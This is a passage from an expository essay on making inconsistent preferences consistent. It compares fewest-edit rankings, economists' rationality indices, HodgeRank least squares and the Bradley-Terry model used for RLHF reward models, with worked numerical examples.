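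Finding only the top option is also hard. *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* (2021) proves that checking whether a given option comes first in some Slater ordering is as hard as any problem we could solve quickly if we could get the answers to a batch of NP questions all at once. Most researchers believe this class includes problems harder than any in NP.

These results concern the worst case, and many tables are much easier to convert. We can divide the options into groups connected by cycles and rank each group separately. In the example, this leaves only the order of A, B and C to work out.

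For a group of moderate size, we can find the best ranking without checking every one. If the best ranking of a set ends with x, the part above x must be the best ranking of the other options. We can therefore find the fewest reversals needed for every pair, then for every set of three, and so on up to the whole group. Twenty options have only about a million subsets, but each further option doubles the number, and fifty options have about 10¹⁵.

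Integer programming is another exact method. It sets x(i, j) to 1 if i ranks above j and to 0 otherwise, and minimises the total margin of the reversed approvals while requiring

x(i, j) + x(j, k) + x(k, i) ≤ 2

for every three options. When every pair has a strict order, any cycle implies a cycle of three, so this condition rules out all cycles. Fifty options give 1,225 pairs and 39,200 of these constraints. General-purpose solvers can often handle problems of this size, but nothing guarantees that they will finish quickly.

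Tables that are nearly consistent are also easier. *Faster FAST(Feedback Arc Set in Tournaments)* gives an exact algorithm for complete tables of strict approvals, with a running time of

n^O(1) × 2^O(√k),

where k is the smallest possible number of reversals. It uses the number of options that the agent approves over each option. In a consistent ranking, these numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on from the top. Each reversal changes two of them by one, so with few reversals they show roughly where each option belongs.

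When finding an exact answer would take too long, we can accept an approximate one. According to Song and colleagues, the problem has a polynomial-time approximation scheme for complete tables. For any chosen percentage, such as 1 percent, some algorithm finds a ranking that reverses at most that percentage more approvals than the minimum, in time bounded by a power of the number of options. The time can rise steeply as the percentage falls. For weighted answers, *Approximation Schemes for the Betweenness Problem in Tournaments and Related Ranking Problems* requires the total weight on every pair to lie between two fixed positive bounds. The sixty answers meet this requirement because every pair has ten, but a table with missing pairs does not.

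An exact search can also start from an approximate ranking. *Faster Algorithms for Feedback Arc Set Tournament, Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (2010) begins with a ranking that reverses at most twice the minimum number of approvals, then searches nearby rankings for the one that reverses the fewest.

However, a ranking can contradict nearly as few answers as the best ranking and still put the wrong option first. In the example, the ranking C, A, B, D contradicts 13 answers, only 18 percent more than the best ranking does, but an agent that followed it would choose C instead of A.

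### How often the answer is unique

*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* reports how many rankings tie for the fewest edits. For up to five options, niplav ran EGEDmin on every possible graph, and for six and seven, on samples:

| Options | Graphs | Average number of tied rankings | Graphs with a unique answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 512 | 2.6 | 28% |
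| 4 | 65,536 | 4.9 | 16% |
| 5 | 33,554,432 | 9.4 | 10% |
| 6 | 90,927 (sample) | 18.1 | 6% |
| 7 | 1,580 (sample) | 36.4 | 4% |

The average roughly doubles with each option from three onwards, and niplav conjectures that it grows without limit.

Most of these ties come from gaps and indifferences rather than cycles. In the full set of graphs, each pair is equally likely to be in any of its four states. A gap or an indifference takes one edit to convert to either order, so on average half the pairs don't favor one order over the other. Among graphs with a strict preference on every pair, the average number of orders that need the fewest edits is 1.5 for both three and four options, and 75 percent of the graphs have a unique answer in both cases.

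Examples in an earlier draft, niplav's *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, illustrate both causes. If an agent with three options approves only A over B, then C can go anywhere in the ranking, so three rankings tie without any cycle. Another graph has seven options, seven approvals and a single cycle of five options. The algorithm can break the cycle in five places, and 14 pairs have no approval, so 49 rankings tie.

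A cycle doesn't always produce a tie, though. Suppose an agent ranks A, B, C and D in that order, except that it approves D over A. This creates several cycles, but they all include that approval, so reversing it is the only way to break them all with one change.

When rankings tie, niplav suggests in a later essay treating them as votes, or as rival moral theories that we are unsure about. This doesn't help with the three tied rankings in the main example. They follow the same pattern as the three film rankings, so majority voting brings back the original cycle. A Borda count, which gives each option points for its position in each ranking, gives A, B and C the same total. We need more information, such as the margins, to choose between them.

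### Dropping whole observations

Houtman and Maks (1985), in *Determining All Maximal Data Subsets Consistent with Revealed Preference*, studied a similar problem with shoppers' purchases. Their graph has a dot for each purchase and an arrow for each revealed preference between purchases. They remove the fewest purchases needed to eliminate every cycle. The number removed, or the share of the data it represents, is the Houtman-Maks index.

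The algorithm picks a purchase and tries both dropping it and keeping it. To keep a purchase, the algorithm removes its dot from the graph and draws an arrow from each dot that pointed to it to each dot it pointed to. If this gives another dot an arrow to itself, the algorithm must drop the purchase that dot represents.

For example, the shopper's three purchases form a cycle, with arrows from X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. If the algorithm keeps X, it adds an arrow from Z to Y. If it also keeps Y, Z gets an arrow to itself, so it must drop Z. Trying the other possibilities shows that dropping any one purchase is enough. The algorithm saves time by abandoning any attempt that can't match the best solution so far. Heufer and Hjertstrand (2015) say in *Consistent subsets* that it still isn't feasible for larger data sets, and they use integer programming instead.

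One purchase can have many arrows, because the shopper may have passed over many other bundles. Dropping the purchase removes all its arrows but counts only once, so the best solution may differ from the one that removes the fewest arrows. For pairwise answers the two are the same, since each answer has only one arrow. To make the sixty answers consistent with a strict ranking, we must drop at least 11, the same 11 that the Kemeny ordering contradicts.

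### The nearest ranking as welfare

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, argue that the Houtman-Maks index ignores how serious each mistake is. Someone who picks the second best of ten options has made a smaller mistake than someone who picks the worst. Their swaps index counts how many available options rank above the chosen one, which is 1 in one case and 9 in the other. If f(M, a) is the share of observations in which the person chose a from the menu M, the index is the smallest value that any ranking P gives to

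Σ f(M, a) × (number of options in M that P ranks above a).

When every menu has two options, each mistake counts as 1, so the ranking with the lowest value is the Kemeny ordering. For the sixty answers, the index is 11/60, or about 0.18.

With larger menus, the Houtman-Maks index and the swaps index can disagree. Apesteguia and Ballester applied both to an experiment in which 128 people aged 7, 11 or 21 each chose from 11 menus. Seventy were perfectly consistent, and for the rest the two indices had a rank correlation of 0.97. But one person's choices became consistent once two were dropped, although those two required five swaps in total. For another person, three choices had to be dropped, and each required one swap. The first person is therefore more consistent than the second by the Houtman-Maks index, but less consistent by the swaps index.

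*Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) shows that, for purchases from infinitely many possible bundles, the Houtman-Maks index gives a perfect score only to consistent data but can jump after a tiny change in the data. The swaps index changes smoothly, but it can give a perfect score to data that no utility function of the required kind explains.

Apesteguia and Ballester also interpret the nearest ranking as an estimate of the person's welfare, and they support this with a theorem. Suppose someone has a true ranking but makes mistakes, and for any two options she chooses the better one more often than the worse one, counting all the menus that contain both. Then no ranking needs fewer swaps than the true one. This is because any other ranking must place two neighbouring options in the wrong order, and exchanging them never increases the number of swaps. Repeating this step eventually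 leads to the true ranking. The theorem covers several standard models of error, such as independent random errors in how someone values each option.

However, the theorem gives little support for converting a cycle. For pairwise questions, it assumes the majority answer about every pair agrees with the true ranking, so the majority answers must already be transitive. The sixty answers violate this condition. We could still suppose that the cycle arose by chance and would disappear if we asked more often, but we would then be relying on a theory about the agent's errors rather than on the count alone.

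The assumption can also fail when someone overlooks good options. Suppose a person prefers a café on a side street to one on the main road, but notices the side-street café only 20 percent of the time and the main-road café 90 percent of the time. If she goes to her favourite of those she notices, she chooses the side-street café 20 percent of the time and the main-road café 72 percent of the time, so the swaps method ranks the main-road café higher. Apesteguia and Ballester recognise this problem and suggest different weights for different pairs of options, but choosing the weights requires knowing enough about the person's attention.

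The swaps index may also be a poor measure of how rational someone is. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) objects that it largely ignores violations of stochastic transitivity. Suppose one person always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, while another chooses A over B, B over C and A over C 51 percent of the time each. If we ask about each pair equally often, the best ranking contradicts a third of the first person's choices and 49 percent of the second's. The swaps index therefore rates the first person as more rational, although their choices form a cycle and the second person's most common choices are transitive.

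Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, argue that economists should not infer welfare without a model of how people choose. Results that support the swaps method tend to depend on such models. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026), for example, models choice as a mixture of quick and deliberate thinking. It proves that, if the two kinds of thinking are consistent with each other, people who deliberate more have a lower swaps index.

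Apesteguia and Ballester advise caution about the nearest ranking when the index is high. A low index can also mislead, because the method corrects rare choices and keeps common ones. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* describes a hypothetical AI assistant that makes a gambling addict's preferences consistent so that he stops losing money at the casino. If he chooses the casino over staying at home on nine evenings out of ten, the nearest ranking may well put the casino first, and an assistant that used this ranking would treat his evenings at home as mistakes.

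## Conversion by least squares

The methods above return a ranking, which can take impractically long to find. Least squares instead quickly computes scores whose differences match the margins as closely as possible. Jiang, Lim and colleagues proposed the method in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) for collections of ratings such as Netflix's, in which most people have rated only a few films. In the version published in 2010, they call it HodgeRank, after Hodge theory, the branch of geometry that explains how it works.

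### Scores from margins

Let m(x, y) be the margin of x over y, and s(x) the score of x. HodgeRank chooses the scores that minimise

Σ [s(x) − s(y) − m(x, y)]², summed over all pairs.

Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, so we can require the scores to add up to zero. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which means that the errors for each option x cancel out:

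Σ_y [s(x) − s(y) − m(x, y)] = 0.

If the agent has compared all n options equally often, this simplifies to

s(x) = (1/n) Σ_y m(x, y).

An option's score is therefore its average margin, with its margin against itself counted as 0. Ranking options by this score is equivalent to the Borda count.

In the example, leaving out D for now, A has margins of 6 and −2 and scores 4/3. B has margins of −6 and 4, C has margins of 2 and −4, and both score −2/3. The scores explain only part of each margin:

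| Comparison | Margin | Difference in score | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| B over C | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C over A | 2 | −2 | 4 |

The remainder is a flow of 4 around the cycle, which favours no option because each gains as much as it loses. Every set of margins splits in exactly one way into differences in score and a remainder of this kind. The sum of the squared margins equals the sum of the squared score differences plus the sum of the squared remainders. Here the squared margins add up to 36 + 16 + 4 = 56, of which the score differences account for 8 and the remainder for 48.

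Jiang and colleagues call the remainder's share of the squared margins the cyclicity ratio and use it to judge how far we can trust the scores. Here it is 48/56, or about 86 percent, so the scores explain only a seventh. The scores also tie B with C, although the agent approved B over C seven times out of ten. The Kemeny ordering keeps B above C and reverses only the approval of C over A.

### The effect of other options

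Subtracting one score from another shows how much each comparison contributes:

s(A) − s(B) = (1/n) [2m(A, B) + Σ_z (m(A, z) + m(z, B))],

where z runs over the other options. The direct comparison counts twice. Each other option provides an indirect estimate, which counts once. The margins of A over C and C over B are −2 and −4, so C's estimate is −6, and the gap between A and B is (12 − 6)/3 = 2.

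Now suppose we include D. The agent always approved both A and B over D, so the estimate through D is 10 − 10 = 0, and the gap between A and B shrinks to (12 − 6 + 0)/4 = 1.5. The four scores are 3.5 for A, 2 for B, 2 for C and −7.5 for D. The gap shrinks even though the answers about D could not have shown that A was better than B, since ten approvals out of ten is the largest possible margin. With seven options like D instead of one, the gap would be 0.6.

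Other additions can change the order. If D is replaced with an option E that loses to A by 6 answers to 4, and to B and C by 10 to 0, A scores 1.5, while B and C score 2. A falls from first to last among the three, although the answers comparing them have not changed. The Kemeny ordering is still A, B, C, with E at the bottom. Jiang and colleagues list this dependence on other options among the weaknesses of the Borda count.

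Adding D also reduces the cyclicity ratio from 86 percent to 14 percent, because the remainder is now 50 units out of 356. The agent is as inconsistent about A, B and C as before, but the three easy comparisons with D now make up most of the total. The ratio can therefore be low even when there is a serious cycle among the best options, which are often the ones that matter most.

### Finding the contradictions

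We can locate the contradictions by adding up the margins around each set of three options. Jiang and colleagues call the result the curl:

curl(x, y, z) = m(x, y) + m(y, z) + m(z, x).

If the margins were differences in utility, every curl would be zero. For the logarithms of exchange rates, a curl of zero means that nobody can profit by swapping one currency for a second, the second for a third and the third for the first. Jiang and colleagues found no such opportunity, apart from rounding, in the rates between seven major currencies. An agent whose approvals form a cycle is like a market where people can profit from such swaps.

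For A, B and C, the curl is 12. Jiang and colleagues test whether the order of two options is reliable by dividing the curl by three and comparing the result with the gap between the options' scores. For A and B in the full example, the result is 4 and the gap is only 1.5, so their order is doubtful. For A and D, the largest result from any three options that include both is 2 and the gap is 11, so we can trust that A is better. They imagine a food survey with a similar pattern. People disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and also caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. The scores would then be reliable for comparing the two groups, but not for ranking the foods within them.

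They tried the method on six films that Netflix customers had rated in every month for about six years, comparing only ratings that the same customer gave in the same month. The cyclicity ratio was 0.30 when they set each margin to the share of customers who rated one film higher minus the share who rated it lower, and 0.77 when they used the average difference in stars. For a third version, based on ratios of ratings, they report 1.15, which must be a mistake because the remainder can't be larger than the whole. The contradictions mostly involved *Witness* and *October Sky*, the only pair for which a third of a curl exceeded the gap in scores. The three versions also didn't all rank these two films in the same order.

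A nonzero curl doesn't always indicate a cycle. Suppose an agent approves A over both B and C by 6 answers to 4, and B over C by 10 to 0. These approvals are transitive, but the curl is 2 + 10 − 2 = 10. The scores are 4/3 for A, 8/3 for B and −4 for C, so B ranks first even though the agent approves A over both B and C.

This might be reasonable if the margins measured strength of preference. An agent that finds A slightly better than B, and B much better than C, should find A much better than C, so its stated strengths conflict and require some compromise. But if the margins only record how often the agent gave each answer, its majority verdicts already form a ranking, with no obvious reason to change it.

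Jiang and colleagues cite a theorem by Donald Saari and Vincent Merlin on how far the ranking by scores can differ from the Kemeny ordering. The option that one method ranks first always ranks above that method's last option under the other method, but the two rankings can otherwise differ in any way. For the earlier agent, whose Slater ordering was B, C, D, A and whose Kemeny ordering was A, B, C, D, least squares gives a third ranking, B, A, C, D.

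Jiang and colleagues also describe a version that minimises the absolute errors instead of their squares, so that a few extreme margins have less influence. For A, B and C, this version doesn't select a single ranking. The three remainders must add up to 12, because the differences in score cancel around the cycle, so the total absolute error is smallest, at 12, whenever none of them is negative. Scores that rank the options A, B, C or B, C, A or C, A, B can all achieve this, and so can three equal scores.

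Jiang and colleagues don't assume that the remainder is noise. When it is large, they see no reason to think that the scores are more informative about the data than the cycles are. One alternative is to keep the cycles in the model. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (Chau, Gonzalez and Sejdinovic, 2022) extends a standard statistical model by dropping the assumption that each item has a hidden utility, so the model can represent preferences that violate transitivity.

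### Missing comparisons and longer loops

If the agent has not compared every pair, or has compared some more often than others, we multiply each squared error by the number of answers about that pair. The scores are then no longer simple averages, but we can find them by solving n linear equations, which takes on the order of n³ steps. For a thousand options this is about a billion steps, which an ordinary computer can finish in seconds.

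A perfect fit is less reassuring when comparisons are missing. If we had never asked the agent to compare C and A, scores of 16/3 for A, −2/3 for B and −14/3 for C would fit the other two margins exactly. Those scores would imply that A beats C by 10, but C actually beats A by 2.

Missing comparisons also allow a contradiction that we can't find by checking sets of three options. Suppose an agent approves A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A, all by the same margin, and we never ask about A and C or about B and D. Every set of three options is missing a comparison, so we can't calculate a curl, but the approvals still form a cycle and least squares gives all four options the same score. Jiang and colleagues call this kind of remainder harmonic. It can't occur when the agent has compared every pair, because we can then break any longer loop into sets of three.

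Separating the harmonic part from the rest of the remainder can take up to about n⁹ steps, far more than finding the scores. But Jiang and colleagues expect the harmonic part to be rare. They cite a result that, when comparisons are chosen at random, it almost never occurs unless the number of comparisons is in an intermediate range.

### Preferences as directions

Some preferences are about amounts, such as how much wealth or security to have, so there is no short list of options. In a 2020 essay for the organisation Convergence Analysis, based on ideas from Justin Shovelain, Michael Aird described how to represent such preferences as a vector field. Each possible state is a point in space, with an arrow that shows which way the agent would most like to move and how strongly. If the arrows all point uphill on some landscape, the height of the landscape is a utility function.

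Vector fields also have a curl, which measures how fast a stick floating at a given point would rotate if the arrows represented the flow of water. Aird's example is a buyer, Alice, who prefers car A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. We can place the cars on a plane according to their weight and sportiness, and draw a field of arrows that swirls around them. But many fields would fit her four preferences, and Aird had no exact method for choosing one.

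Aird suggested removing the curl with Helmholtz's theorem, which splits suitable fields in three dimensions into an uphill part and a rotating part, but had not yet tried it. In a comment on the essay, a reader pointed out that least squares should work in any number of dimensions. We look for the function u whose slope is closest to the field v in total squared distance. With suitable conditions at the boundary, this means solving

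Δu = div v,

where div v measures how much the arrows spread out from each point and Δu does the same for the slope of u. The solution is unique up to an added constant. This is the continuous version of the equation for the scores.

The result depends on which states we include. Suppose an agent at the point (x, y) always wants to move in the direction (−y, x), which takes it anticlockwise around the origin. If we include all the states within some distance of the origin, the best fit is a constant utility function, because the preferences are purely circular. But if we include only those within some distance of (10, 0), the best fit is u = 10y. The same agent now seems to want as much y as possible, because most of its preferred directions in that region point roughly towards increasing y.

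Removing the curl isn't always enough, either. If the space of possible states has a hole in it, a field can have no curl anywhere and still not come from a utility function. For example, people who live around a lake might always prefer to move anticlockwise along the shore, with a strength that falls in proportion to their distance from the centre of the lake. Their preferences are

v = (−y, x)/(x² + y²),

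which has no curl at any point on land. But each trip around the lake seems to raise their utility by 2π, although it ends where it started. The loop of four options with no comparisons across the middle has the same structure.

The curl may not need to be removed. Another reader, who had thought of a similar model before, told Aird that there is nothing wrong with wanting to move in a circle or a spiral through states of the world. The traveller who pays three fares to return to San Jose may enjoy the trip. This reader thought that the curl would be a mistake only if each point represented a whole history of the world, because someone who likes round trips could then prefer histories that include them. But it is unclear what an arrow between histories would mean, since nobody can move from one to another.

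### Comparison with counting edits

*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* compares least squares with EGEDmin, the method that makes the fewest edits to the agent's graph. To make this possible, niplav ignores the margins, gives every arrow a weight of 1, applies HodgeRank and ranks the options by score, allowing ties. The two methods do as follows on niplav's main criteria:

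| Criterion | Fewest edits | Least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a consistent ranking unchanged | Yes | Yes |
| Running time | NP-hard | Proportional to n³ |
| Number of answers | Up to n! | One, if we allow ties |
| Preserves every consistent subset | No | No |
| Keeps a clearly better group on top | Yes | Conjectured |

On the first criterion, niplav argues that least squares fits a consistent ranking perfectly. This isn't quite right for three or more options. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, a perfect fit would require A to beat C by 2 rather than 1. The order still comes out correctly, because the option in position k of n scores (n + 1 − 2k)/n, which falls steadily from top to bottom.

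HodgeRank returns a single answer partly by convention. For the agent that approves A over B and has never compared C with either, EGEDmin returns three rankings, but HodgeRank scores A at ½, B at −½ and C at 0, which gives the ranking A, C, B. C is in the middle only because the algorithm picks the smallest scores that fit, and any other score for C would fit equally well.

The fourth criterion is about preferences that are already consistent. Someone might have a clear ranking of fruits and another of dairy products, but contradict herself about food in general. A good conversion should leave the two clear rankings alone. niplav looks at every subset of options that the agent ranks consistently and that can't include another option without losing this property. The table shows how often all of these subsets survive and what share of them survives on average:

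| Options | All survive: least squares | All survive: fewest edits | Average share: least squares | Average share: fewest edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 98.4% | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| 4 | 96.5% | 94.4% | 0.978 | 0.984 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 80.1% | 0.932 | 0.969 |
| 6 | 75.8% | 79.4% | 0.879 | 0.950 |
| 7 | 63.9% | 69.3% | 0.831 | 0.932 |

For five options, least squares is more likely than EGEDmin to preserve everything, but it preserves less on average. When it loses something, it loses about 54 percent of the subsets, compared with about 16 percent for EGEDmin. For six and seven options, where niplav used samples of graphs, EGEDmin does better on both measures.

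The figure of 80.1 percent for five options is uncertain, because niplav's count is 7,803,263 graphs out of 33,554,432, which is only 23 percent. The counts for three and four options don't match their percentages either. The percentages are probably more reliable, since checking three options by hand shows that the percentage is correct and the count is wrong. But 80.1 percent looks low between 94.4 percent for four options and 79.4 percent for six, so least squares may not really have an advantage for five.

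The comparison's treatment of ties also favours least squares. niplav counts a ranking as preserved even if the conversion makes some of its options equal, so a method that declared all options equally good would get a perfect result. This explains the first row of the table. When three options form a cycle, least squares makes them equal, which counts as preserving all three approvals. EGEDmin returns three strict rankings, each of which reverses one approval.

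The last criterion applies when the agent strictly approves every option in one group over every option outside it. EGEDmin always keeps such a group on top. niplav conjectures that least squares does too, after checking every graph with up to five options and random graphs with up to 13. The proof is easy if the agent has a strict preference between every two options. Suppose the upper group has t options and the lower group has b. An upper option has at least b wins and at most t − 1 losses, and a lower option has at most b − 1 wins and at least t losses, so the upper option's score is higher by at least 2/n.

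This works only because every arrow has the same weight. In the example where the agent approves A over both B and C by narrow margins, A on its own is a clearly better group, but least squares with margins puts B first.

### Two criteria that conflict

No method that returns strict rankings can preserve every consistent subset in at least one of them and also keep the number of rankings manageable. niplav proves this with k separate cycles of three options each, stacked so that the agent approves everything in one cycle over everything in the cycles below it:

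1. A consistent subset can include only two options from each cycle, because all three would form a cycle. There are three ways to choose the two, and so 3ᵏ of the largest possible subsets.
2. A strict ranking agrees with at most two of the three approvals in each cycle, so it preserves at most 2ᵏ of these subsets.
3. Preserving all of them therefore takes at least (3/2)ᵏ rankings.

With 30 options this means at least 58 rankings, and with 300 options more than 10¹⁷. Any method that lists them all must take correspondingly long. But niplav notes that a shorter description might be possible, because the choices in different cycles are independent. In this example, we could list each cycle's possible rankings separately.

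Ties are another way to avoid the problem. Least squares makes the three options in each cycle equal and puts the cycles in the right order. This gives a single answer that preserves every subset by niplav's definition, but the agent loses all its preferences within the cycles. If we required those preferences to remain strict, least squares would preserve none of the 3ᵏ subsets.

### Whether the scores are expected utilities

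The differences between HodgeRank's scores are meaningful, but they can't measure more than the margins do, so the scores can't simply be used as expected utilities. Suppose someone is offered each pair from $10, $11 and $1 million ten times, and always takes the larger amount. Every margin is then 10, and the scores are −20/3, 0 and 20/3. If these were expected utilities, he would find $11 for certain exactly as good as a coin toss between $10 and $1 million, which almost nobody would.

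We could replace the margins with strengths of preference measured from choices between gambles. If these strengths were consistent, meaning that the strength of A over B plus that of B over C always equalled that of A over C, the scores would be expected utilities. Otherwise, the differences between scores would be the closest consistent approximation to the measured strengths.

However, preferences about gambles can contradict each other in ways that a single strength for each pair of outcomes can't record. For example, an agent choosing between gambles that yield either A or B might prefer a 90 percent chance of A to an 80 percent chance, but a 30 percent chance of A to a 40 percent chance. The first preference implies that A is better than B, and the second implies the reverse. We could draw an arrow in each direction, but the graph would no longer show which gambles the agent preferred.

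The best-known contradiction of this kind comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people who consider these two choices prefer the first gamble in the first choice and the fourth in the second. We can describe them as lotteries with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice: gamble 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
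| Second choice: gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Second choice: gamble 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Within each choice, the two gambles pay the same on tickets 12 to 100. By the independence axiom, those tickets shouldn't affect the decision, and the other tickets are identical in the two choices. With utilities in place of money, preferring gamble 1 to gamble 2 requires

0.11 u($1 million) > 0.10 u($5 million) + 0.01 u($0),

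and preferring gamble 4 to gamble 3 requires the opposite. No expected-utility function can satisfy both.

A graph of the three amounts of money can't show this conflict, because these people prefer more money to less. If we instead treat the four gambles as the options, the graph has two arrows, from gamble 1 to gamble 2 and from gamble 4 to gamble 3. It contains no cycle, and least squares fits it with no remainder. The contradiction appears only when we compare the gambles' prizes and probabilities.

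*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* therefore also considers arbitrary relations over all possible lotteries. These can represent any contradiction, including the Allais choices. But even two outcomes can be combined into infinitely many lotteries, so a relation over them may have no finite description. niplav found no algorithm that makes such relations consistent.

If we have a finite list of choices and the strength of the preference in each, we can use least squares to find utilities for the outcomes that make the differences in expected utility between the gambles match those strengths as closely as possible. In the Allais choices, the two preferences require the same difference in expected utility to have opposite signs. If they are equally strong, the best fit makes the person indifferent in both choices. With u($0) at 0 and u($5 million) at 1, it sets u($1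 million) at 10/11. If one preference is stronger, the conversion keeps it and reverses the other.

Either way, the person loses at least one preference that she may have had good reason to hold, such as a wish to be certain of becoming a millionaire. In a summary of the research, niplav (2023) explains that the expected-utility axioms were a convenient standard, not an endorsed ideal of rationality. Someone who rejects the independence axiom might prefer to keep both choices unchanged, and Fishburn's pairwise function for lotteries can represent them.

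## Conversion by treating contradictions as noise

Unlike least squares, which approximates the margins, a statistical approach treats each answer as a noisy report of a fixed utility function and fits the utilities that make the recorded answers most probable. Cycles don't need to be corrected, because an agent with a consistent ranking can produce them through occasional mistakes. The method assumes that every cycle arises this way, but evidence from people and language models suggests that some don't.

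### The Bradley-Terry model

The most common version is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option x a utility u(x) and sets the probability that the agent approves x over y at

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(u(y) − u(x))).

The probability is the logistic function of the difference in utility. Equal utilities give a probability of 50 percent, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 percent. Adding the same amount to every utility does not change the probabilities.

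Let n(x, y) be the number of times the agent approved x over y. If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of P(x over y), raised to the power n(x, y), over all pairs in both orders. Taking the logarithm and changing the sign turns this into a loss to minimise:

L = Σ n(x, y) ln(1 + e^(u(y) − u(x))).

An answer that agrees with the fitted utilities adds little to the loss. An answer that contradicts them adds more, roughly in proportion to the difference in utility. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each utility is zero, which means that the model predicts the right total number of approvals for every option:

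Σ_y N(x, y) P(x over y) = Σ_y n(x, y),

where N(x, y) is the number of times the agent compared x with y. If it compared all pairs equally often, an option with more approvals in total must therefore have a higher utility. The ranking is then the same as under least squares and the Borda count, though the distances between options can differ.

If we leave out D for now, A received 12 approvals in the table of sixty answers, and B and C received 9 each. The fit therefore gives B and C equal utility. A won 12 of its 20 comparisons, or 60 percent, and to match that rate its utility must be higher than theirs by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

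| Comparison | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 60% |
| B over C | 70% | 50% |
| C over A | 60% | 40% |

Every prediction is 20 percentage points too low in the direction of the cycle. Predicting 50 percent for every pair gives an average loss of 0.693 per answer, and predicting the observed frequencies gives 0.595. The fitted utilities give 0.680, so they achieve only about 14 percent of the possible improvement.

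Developers of language models use the same loss on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a neural network called a reward model learns to assign scores that fit the comparisons. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) describes Bradley-Terry as the typical way to fit reward models. Because a reward model computes scores from the text, it can also score responses that nobody has compared.

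### Options that never win

If we include D, which lost all thirty of its comparisons, there is no best fit. Lowering D's utility further always makes those thirty answers more probable, which reduces the loss.

L. R. Ford gave the general condition in 1957. A finite best fit exists exactly when, however we divide the options into two groups, each group contains an option that has beaten one in the other. If one group has never lost to the other, raising all its utilities together always improves the fit. A, B and C meet the condition because each has beaten both of the others. The model can't produce finite utilities for an agent that always gives the same answers and never contradicts itself, because that agent's best option never loses.

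Someone who only wants a ranking can avoid the problem. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) accept any ranking for which utilities in that order can bring the loss arbitrarily close to its lower limit. For the sixty answers, this puts D last and leaves A, B and C as before. D then has no effect on the gap between A and B, whereas under least squares it shrank that gap by a quarter.

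The usual way to obtain finite utilities is to add a penalty for large ones, such as (λ/2) Σ u(x)². But the result depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Utility of B and C above D | Chance of A, otherwise D, that is as good as B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 92% |
| 0.01 | 6.3 | 94% |

The last column shows what the utilities would imply about gambles if we treated them as expected utilities. The agent's answers are the same in every row, so the differences between rows come entirely from our choice of penalty.

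### Kirchner's experiment

In 2022 Jan Kirchner, a participant in the AI Safety Camp, tested whether a neural network could recover a utility function from contradictory comparisons. He started from von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, which requires a person to sort all the outcomes and then compare each one with gambles between the best and the worst. One wrong answer could spoil the sorting, and he doubted anyone would have the patience for the gambles. He therefore assumed that people perceive utilities with normally distributed errors. He replaced the resulting formula with the logistic function, which is similar but simpler, and this gave him the Bradley-Terry loss.

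Kirchner trained a small network on comparisons between items in an ordered list. With consistent answers, the loss was close to zero after 20,000 training steps, and the utilities were about evenly spaced. When he made 10 percent of the choices random, the network still found the right order. When he put a cycle into the comparisons, it produced what he considered a reasonable approximation of the utility function, with the outcomes near the cycle squashed together. He found this result the most exciting. If people can't reliably tell which of two outcomes they prefer, the two probably have similar utilities, so the network might measure distances between nearby outcomes without any gambles.

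Consistent answers contain no information about how far apart the items are, and they don't have a finite best fit, so the equal steps must come from the way he trained the network. Random answers leave the order intact because the fit depends on total approvals. If every answer has the same chance of being wrong, and that chance is below one half, a better item still gets more approvals on average.

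The squashing happens because outcomes in a cycle can win equally often. Suppose three neighbouring outcomes form a cycle and all the other answers are consistent. Each of the three beats one of the other two and everything below them, so they have the same number of wins and the best fit gives them the same utility. An agent that answered at random about these three would get the same utilities on average, and the same loss, because the model predicts 50 percent for each of their comparisons either way. Kirchner's interpretation is therefore right for an agent that can't decide, but not for one that gives the same circular answers every time, because that agent can tell the outcomes apart.

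One reader asked why Kirchner needed a neural network for a short list, when a table with one number per item can represent any utility function. Another suggested a method like the Elo ratings of chess players, which go up or down after each game. Kirchner agreed that he should have included an Elo-like method for comparison, but replied that a network can estimate a new item's utility from similar items, while Elo gives every new item the same starting score. His experiment didn't test this.

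The reader who had suggested a table also pointed out that some utility function always fits best, even when the answers are highly contradictory, so finding one doesn't show that the agent's preferences are close to consistent. Kirchner proposed checking whether the fit predicts answers better than a coin flip. The utilities for A, B and C predict answers only slightly better than chance, and utilities fitted to a cycle of unanimous approvals do no better than chance. The same reader thought it "kind of scary" to approximate highly inconsistent preferences with a utility function, and suggested that an AI could point out the contradictions and ask people to resolve them.

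### Raters who disagree

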